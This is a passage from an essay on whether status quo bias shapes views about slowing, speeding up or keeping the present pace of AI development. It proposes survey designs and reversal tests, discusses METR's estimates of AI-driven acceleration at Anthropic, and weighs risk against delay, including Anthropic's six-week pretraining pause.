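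### What a poll about the pace of AI can show

Suppose a pollster asks whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its present speed, and 60% say slower, 15% say faster and 25% want no change. If the status quo is the present speed, the 60% are asking for a change, so it would be hard for someone who favours acceleration to dismiss them as just afraid of change.

We can use Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations to estimate what people would say if nobody told them which speed was the present one. Support for slower AI would rise from 60% to 0.60/0.83, or about 72%, and support for faster AI would rise from 15% to about 18%. Support for the present speed would fall from 25% to (0.25 − 0.17)/0.83, or about 10%. Four times as many people would still want slower AI as faster AI. We shouldn't take these numbers literally, because the equations are based on students' answers to questions about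 other subjects, but they show that removing status quo bias could make a slowdown more popular.

The critic has a better argument if people want AI to go slower because they are attached to the present world. The pollster could investigate this by also asking whether people would like AI to be a little less capable than it is today. Someone who rejects both more and less capable AI may be attached to today's models, but someone who would happily go back to the models of 2023 isn't, though nostalgia might explain her preference.

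People can also want slower AI because they have thought about the risks, as Greenblatt has. Researchers can't tell from a single answer of "slower" or "faster" whether someone has done this. For example, "faster" could come from a patient who has compared the risks or from an investor who hasn't.

"Slower" is ambiguous as well. Dean Ball wants a speed between today's and the speed AI will reach if nobody intervenes, so he could honestly give either answer. A pollster needs to say which of those two speeds she is comparing with.

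The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the facts are the same. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When one programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72% of people preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When the researchers described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it.

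That is an unusually large difference. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in terms of either gains or losses. The average effect in studies that showed each version to a different group was d = 0.50. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22. At that size, a random reader of one wording would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other about 56% of the time.

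These experiments don't test status quo bias, but they suggest that pollsters should be careful with wording. People may respond differently to "starting now would save a million patients" and "waiting would let a million patients die." A poll could get a majority for either side by describing the effect on patients as lives saved and the effect of disasters as deaths, or the reverse.

### A survey that could detect the bias

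A researcher could adapt the water question to test whether the present speed influences people's answers. She would describe an imaginary country to avoid misleading anyone about the real one. She could measure the speed of AI there by how many months it takes for the length of the jobs AI can do unaided to double. Everyone would read the same account of the benefits and dangers of doubling every 4, 8 or 16 months. She would randomly assign people to four groups, telling the first that the present figure is 4 months, the second that it is 8 and the third that it is 16. She wouldn't tell the fourth group the present figure.

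Everyone would then choose a speed. The influence of the status quo would be

(average choice when the present figure is 16 − average choice when it is 4) / (16 − 4).

If the averages were 11 months and 8 months, the result would be 3/12, or 0.25, which is close to the figure for water. A result of zero would mean that the present speed didn't affect the average choice. Most people in every group might still want AI to slow down, but the researcher could then say that attachment to the present speed wasn't the reason.

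She should also apply the reversal test by asking each person whether a slightly faster pace would be better, and whether a slightly slower one would be.

This version wouldn't separate attachment to the present speed from a preference for doing nothing. To separate them, the researcher could tell one group that AI development will speed up unless parliament passes a law to keep it at its present speed, and another group that it will slow down unless parliament passes an equally costly law to do the same. People with different preferences should answer as follows.

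| What the person wants | Law to stop AI speeding up | Law to stop AI slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| The present speed | Supports | Supports |
| No intervention | Opposes | Opposes |
| Slower AI | Supports | Opposes |
| Faster AI | Opposes | Supports |

Let a be the percentage who support the law against speeding up, and b the percentage who support the law against slowing down. People who want slower AI add only to a, and people who want faster AI add only to b. People who want the present speed add to both, and people who want no intervention add to neither. So if everyone fits one of the four rows,

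a + b − 100 = (percentage who want the present speed) − (percentage who want no intervention).

For example, if 70% support the first law and 50% support the second, at least 20% of people want to keep the present speed. If the figures are 60% and 20%, at least 20% don't want parliament to intervene. A poll that asked only about the first law would show majority support in both cases but not reveal this difference.

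The researcher would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them. That number is manageable for an online survey.

It would be harder to stop people from treating the present speed of AI development as evidence. Baron and Ritov ran into this problem when they told people how many children had died of flu in the past and how many would die in the coming year without a vaccine. They varied only the past figure, which should have made no difference once people knew the forecast. But in a follow-up with 29 people, 16 were more willing to vaccinate when the past figure was higher. Some explained that a bad year made the flu seem more dangerous, even though the forecast was the same.

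People might reason about AI in the same way. If they read that AI already doubles its abilities every four months in a country that has come to no serious harm, they may conclude that this speed is fairly safe. They could be right, so the researcher shouldn't count this as bias. To discourage this inference, she could tell everyone that the present speed began only last week, because of an accident at a chip factory, which would make it poor evidence of safety. She could also ask people afterwards for the reasons for their choices, as Baron and Ritov did, although people who are biased may not know it.

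## Applying the tests to slower, faster and unchanged AI development

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down. A researcher can specify how fast AI is advancing in an invented country, but in the real world it isn't obvious what to measure. "Pace" might mean when some capability arrives, how much capabilities grow each year, or how much money goes into AI. These can move in different directions. If companies followed Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence quickly and then pause before deploying it, capabilities would grow fast, but people would get superintelligence later than they could have.

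### How fast is AI advancing?

One measure of AI progress is the length of the coding tasks that models can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length used to double about every seven months, but among models released since 2024 it has doubled about every three and a half months. It now grows roughly tenfold a year instead of threefold. Companies put a lot of effort into coding, so AI may be improving more slowly at other things.

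Measuring by revenue gives a different result. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eight times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total would have grown faster even if neither company's growth had sped up.

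Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, METR's estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

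Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

What "today's pace" means also depends on whether AI development sped up or jumped ahead once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no change in speed afterwards. He thinks the data on unreleased models rule this out. A single jump would bring later capabilities forward but leave the pace where it was in 2025, so people who wanted to keep today's pace would be asking for the 2025 pace, not a faster one.

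### Why the present pace may not last

Someone might assume that AI will keep advancing at its new speed if nobody interferes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, explains why this is unlikely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra treats capabilities as the product of better software and more computing power. Let s be the rate at which better software raises capabilities and c the rate at which extra computing power does, so that the overall pace is s + c. To double the pace without adding computing power any faster, the software part has to rise to

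2(s + c) − c = 2s + c.

If software and computing power used to contribute equally, software now has to improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as computing power, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Because she is unsure how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she puts the labour needed at four to nine times what it was. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. She guesses that researchers at Anthropic now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI, while their own informal estimate is twelve times.

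If AI's help stopped growing, progress would therefore gradually slow again. Cotra expects AI's help to keep growing as models improve, and Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Keeping the present pace is a different policy from leaving AI alone, because it will require restraining AI if Cotra is right and promoting it if AI's help levels off.

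### Who rejects both slower and faster?

A fair reversal test would use small changes in pace instead of a worldwide ban and an all-out race. Would it be better if AI improved 5% more slowly next year than it does now? Would it be better if it improved 5% faster?

| Policy | Slightly slower than today | Slightly faster than today | What its supporters need to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Better | Worse | Why AI should stop here, or what should end the halt |
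| Slow down | Better | Worse | Why AI should slow down this much and no more |
| Leave AI alone | Worse if it takes a law | Fine if it happens by itself | Why the default is better than a small restriction or a small subsidy |
| Speed up | Worse | Better | How much speed would be too much |

None of these people has to claim that today's pace is the best one. The reversal test casts suspicion only on someone who rejects both a slightly slower and a slightly faster pace, and hardly anyone in the public debate does. But each of them prefers some pace, and one can ask the same two questions about that pace.

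The reversal test also applies to people who want to leave AI alone. Bostrom and Ord use it this way in discussing inequality, where they suggest that anyone who opposes both more and less redistribution should explain why the default amount is best. A senator who opposes a small tax on AI training runs but would welcome a small subsidy for them wants AI to develop faster. If she opposes both, she could be asked why the default is best. If she answers that governments usually make things worse, she has given a reason, and her critics should argue with her about governments instead of accusing her of bias.

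Supporters of a halt need to say when it would end. Sanders and Casar would keep their halt in place until a new agency has rules in place. Lifland wants to prevent AI that could endanger humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Neither position implies that AI's capabilities in December 2026 are ideal. Someone who wanted a permanent halt would have to explain why AI became powerful enough just when people started debating a ban, unless they also wanted to withdraw the models released this year.

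Amodei wants AI to slow down but expects that "progress will still seem fast". He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and a critic can ask why the wait shouldn't be 30 days or 180. His proposal would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, which suggests that he regards the number as a first guess. If so, he doesn't have to prove that it is exactly right, but he should be willing to shorten the wait as well as lengthen it.

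Barnett, who wants acceleration, has said he would wait a year for AI if this lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, so he presumably wouldn't hurry it by a year if that raised the risk by ten. He still has to say what he would do if the change in risk were only one point.

### Could today's pace be the best one?

Bostrom and Ord's four possible justifications for rejecting both small changes need some adapting to apply to AI development, because they concern human bodies and minds.

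In AI, the nearest thing to natural selection is competition between companies and countries. It tends to reward speed, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned, whether or not speed is good for people. Natural selection can correct a heart that beats too fast because the animal itself is harmed, but a company that moves too fast may keep the profits while most of the harm falls on other people.

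Competition can also reward caution. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He is not a neutral witness, but it is plausible that companies copy whatever attracts talented staff. However, he admits that being the leading company, which makes this influence stronger, also accelerates the field. And if METR is right that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025, even a process that rewarded the right speed would have had very little time to reach it.

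Transition costs are a better reason to keep the present pace. Slowing down would require inspectors, and expensive chips might sit idle. One signatory of the July letter warns that a bad implementation could make matters worse. Speeding up would require new power stations and chip factories. But the death of a patient who has to wait longer for a cure is part of what makes a slower pace itself better or worse, not a transition cost. And if AI accelerates by default, leaving it alone brings transition costs too, because schools and employers have less time to adjust to each change.

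The strongest justification for waiting is that a company can release a system later but can't undo a catastrophe, so waiting is valuable as long as researchers learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 95% chance of being safe and worth 100 units, and a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage. Releasing it immediately is worth 95 − 50 = 45 units on average. Waiting a year loses 2 units. If researchers find out by then whether the system is safe, they will release it only if it is, so waiting is worth 95 − 2 = 93. If they find out nothing and release it anyway, waiting is worth 43, which is less than releasing it immediately.

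That is mostly an argument for going slower. It also counts against slowing down if that would cause irreversible losses too. Some are plausible, since patients die in the meantime, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A person could reasonably worry about both kinds of loss and reject both changes, but she would still need a reason to think that the losses balance at today's pace. It isn't enough that people have survived this pace so far, because AI that improves at a steady rate keeps becoming more powerful, and in a year the same pace will lead to systems nobody has dealt with before.

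A person-affecting view doesn't by itself justify the present pace either. Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in three years by default and that the risk falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's timing model without discounting, the best wait is within six months of that default only if the risk today is between about 24% and 27%. Below that range, people alive today should want superintelligence sooner, and above it they should want it later. Someone might believe that the risk is 25%, but most people who are content with the default probably haven't estimated the risk that precisely.

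The model also suggests a better defence of not caring much about the exact launch date. If the risk today is 25%, the best wait is 2.8 years, which gives people an average of about 1,065 more years to live. Launching immediately or waiting six years gives them 1,050. Someone who accepts these figures can say that a month either way hardly matters, which is different from saying that both changes would be bad. If future generations also count, a mistake about the date could matter much more.

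### Two imaginary emergencies

The double reversal test needs an outside event and a measure that offsets it. For AI, one can construct two such scenarios, and both set today's pace of development at 100.

In the first case, an earthquake destroys several chip factories, and the pace of AI development is about to fall from 100 to 80. The government keeps it at 100 with a permanent subsidy for research. Some years later the factories reopen, and the pace will rise to 120 unless the government ends the subsidy.

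In the second, researchers discover a much better way to train models, and AI development is about to speed up to 120. The government keeps it at 100 with a permanent rule that developers need a licence for large training runs. After some years, researchers have used up most of the gains from the discovery, and the pace will fall to 80 unless the government repeals the rule.

| Event | Pace without the measure | Measure | Pace with the measure | Pace if the measure stays after the event |
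|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | 80 | Research subsidy | 100 | 120 |
| Better training method | 120 | Licensing rule | 100 | 80 |

A voter could easily support both measures when the government introduces them and want to keep both afterwards. By then the subsidy pays the salaries of thousands of scientists, and the licensing office has stopped a few reckless projects. According to the double reversal test, there is a strong case for introducing the subsidy today, without an earthquake, and an equally strong case for introducing the licensing rule. If the government introduced both, the two measures would cancel out and leave the pace at 100.

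If the voter's two decisions were about pace, she would have to think that 120 and 80 are both better than 100. It would be as much of a coincidence for today's pace to be worse than both as for it to be better than both. More likely, she is reluctant to repeal things. She may also like the subsidy and the rule for reasons unrelated to how fast AI improves. We would learn more from her answers if she kept only one of the measures, since a voter who keeps the subsidy and repeals the licensing rule probably wants faster AI.

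This problem doesn't arise with the poisoned water, because people would respond differently to the opposite story. If a harmless mineral entered the water supply and made everyone slightly cleverer, hardly anyone would take a drug to become duller again. Telling the story both ways is therefore a useful check on any double reversal test. If people give the same kind of answer both times, the test hasn't shown which direction they prefer.

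A deeper difference is that AI capabilities accumulate. The poison story ends with people as intelligent as they were at the start, so their last decision resembles the one people face today. But if AI capability is 10 today and grows by 2 a year, it will be 18 when a four-year chip shortage ends. If AI becomes dangerous at 15, a sensible government might keep the subsidy if people have learned to control AI by then, and end it if they haven't. We couldn't infer from either decision whether to subsidise AI now, when capability is 10.

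Part of the second story has already happened. If METR is right, AI's help with research has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, and the legislation Amodei proposes would offset some of this. The first question is therefore no longer hypothetical for people who were happy with the pace in October 2025. If they don't want to offset the increase, they should be able to say why the best pace has doubled too, or why slowing down isn't worth the trouble. They might say that AI now speeds up safety research as well. Lifland isn't convinced, and calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous".

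### The price of a year

A simpler way to look for attachment to the default is to ask two questions. How much extra risk of catastrophe would you accept to get advanced AI a year sooner than it would otherwise arrive? How much would the risk have to fall before you would accept getting it a year later? If you care only about the consequences, your answers should be about the same, because both measure how much risk you think a year is worth.

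Let L be the loss from each year of delay and K the loss from each percentage point of risk. Getting AI a year sooner is worth up to L/K extra points of risk, and getting it a year later is worthwhile if it removes at least L/K points. The two thresholds can differ slightly if L or K changes with the date. In Bostrom's timing model, for example, someone who faces a 20% risk at the planned launch should accept up to 1.90 extra points to launch a year earlier, and should launch a year later only if that removes at least 1.95 points. Both figures assume the model's 2.5% annual death rate.

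Suppose someone would accept only 0.1 extra points to gain a year but would demand a reduction of 2 points to lose one. She will turn down almost every change, whatever the planned date is. The coffee mug experiment found a similar but much smaller gap.

The opposite pattern is worse. A person who accepts 2 extra points of risk to gain a year, and then gives up that year to reduce the risk by 0.1 points, ends up with the original date and 1.9 more points of risk.

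The moral difference between causing and allowing harm can justify some gaps between the added risk a person would accept to speed up AI and the reduction in risk they would demand to delay it. Suppose a legislator counts each death she causes as two deaths she allows, and thinks that blocking a cure causes deaths. She will accept only half as much added risk to speed up AI as she would if she weighted all deaths equally, because she would be causing any catastrophe. She will also demand twice as large a reduction to delay it, because she would be causing the patients' deaths. The reduction she demands is then four times the increase she accepts. A laboratory that gives double weight to the harm it causes should have no gap, because it would cause any catastrophe whether it built the system sooner or later, and would only allow patients to die by holding back. Both the increase it accepts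 and the reduction it demands are half what they would be under equal weighting.

In the 2025 discussion of Grace's essay, Greenblatt said that, all things considered, he would accept a year of delay if it cut existential risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Part of that threshold reflected the danger of waiting in an unstable world. He guessed that each year there was about a 1% chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock would leave AI in less careful hands. When he ignored such shocks and counted only the people who would die during the delay, the threshold fell to 0.002 points, because he gives great weight to the long-term future.

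Other people may accept very different amounts of extinction risk to get AI a year sooner. One participant thought ordinary morality implied something closer to 1 percentage point, because people spend so much on healthcare and so little on preventing extinction. Another found 0.1 points far too high and guessed that society would accept about 0.01. A simple count of deaths among people alive today gives at most about 0.8 points. Barnett's stated views are consistent with any figure from 0.1 to 10 points.

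If a government would refuse to add 0.01 percentage points of risk (one chance in 10,000) to gain a year, it should be willing to lose a year to remove slightly more than that. Greenblatt believes a well-timed pause would remove far more, but no government has imposed one. Bias may be part of the reason, as Greenblatt suspects. But officials may also doubt that a pause would work, or they may never have compared the two choices. Asking them how much added risk they would accept to gain a year, and how much risk a one-year delay would have to remove, would at least show whether they have weighed the trade-off or are only defending the schedule they were given.

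### Six weeks at Anthropic

Near the end of 2026, Anthropic made a small change of the kind these tests are about. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported Amodei's announcement the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei explains, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted time to improve the security around the model and the quality of its alignment, and he says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

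Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is on hold. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a company may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks without much change in when dangerous AI arrives.

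The same modelling suggests that waiting periods would do more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The group predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming acceleration, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

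A small reduction in risk would therefore justify the six-week delay. About 425,000 people die in two and a half days. Even if AI would have saved them all, the delay would be worthwhile on a simple count of deaths if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 19,000. Using Greenblatt's figure of 0.1 percentage points a year, one in 150,000 would be enough. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't bring advanced AI forward by two and a half days if doing so would add more risk than that.
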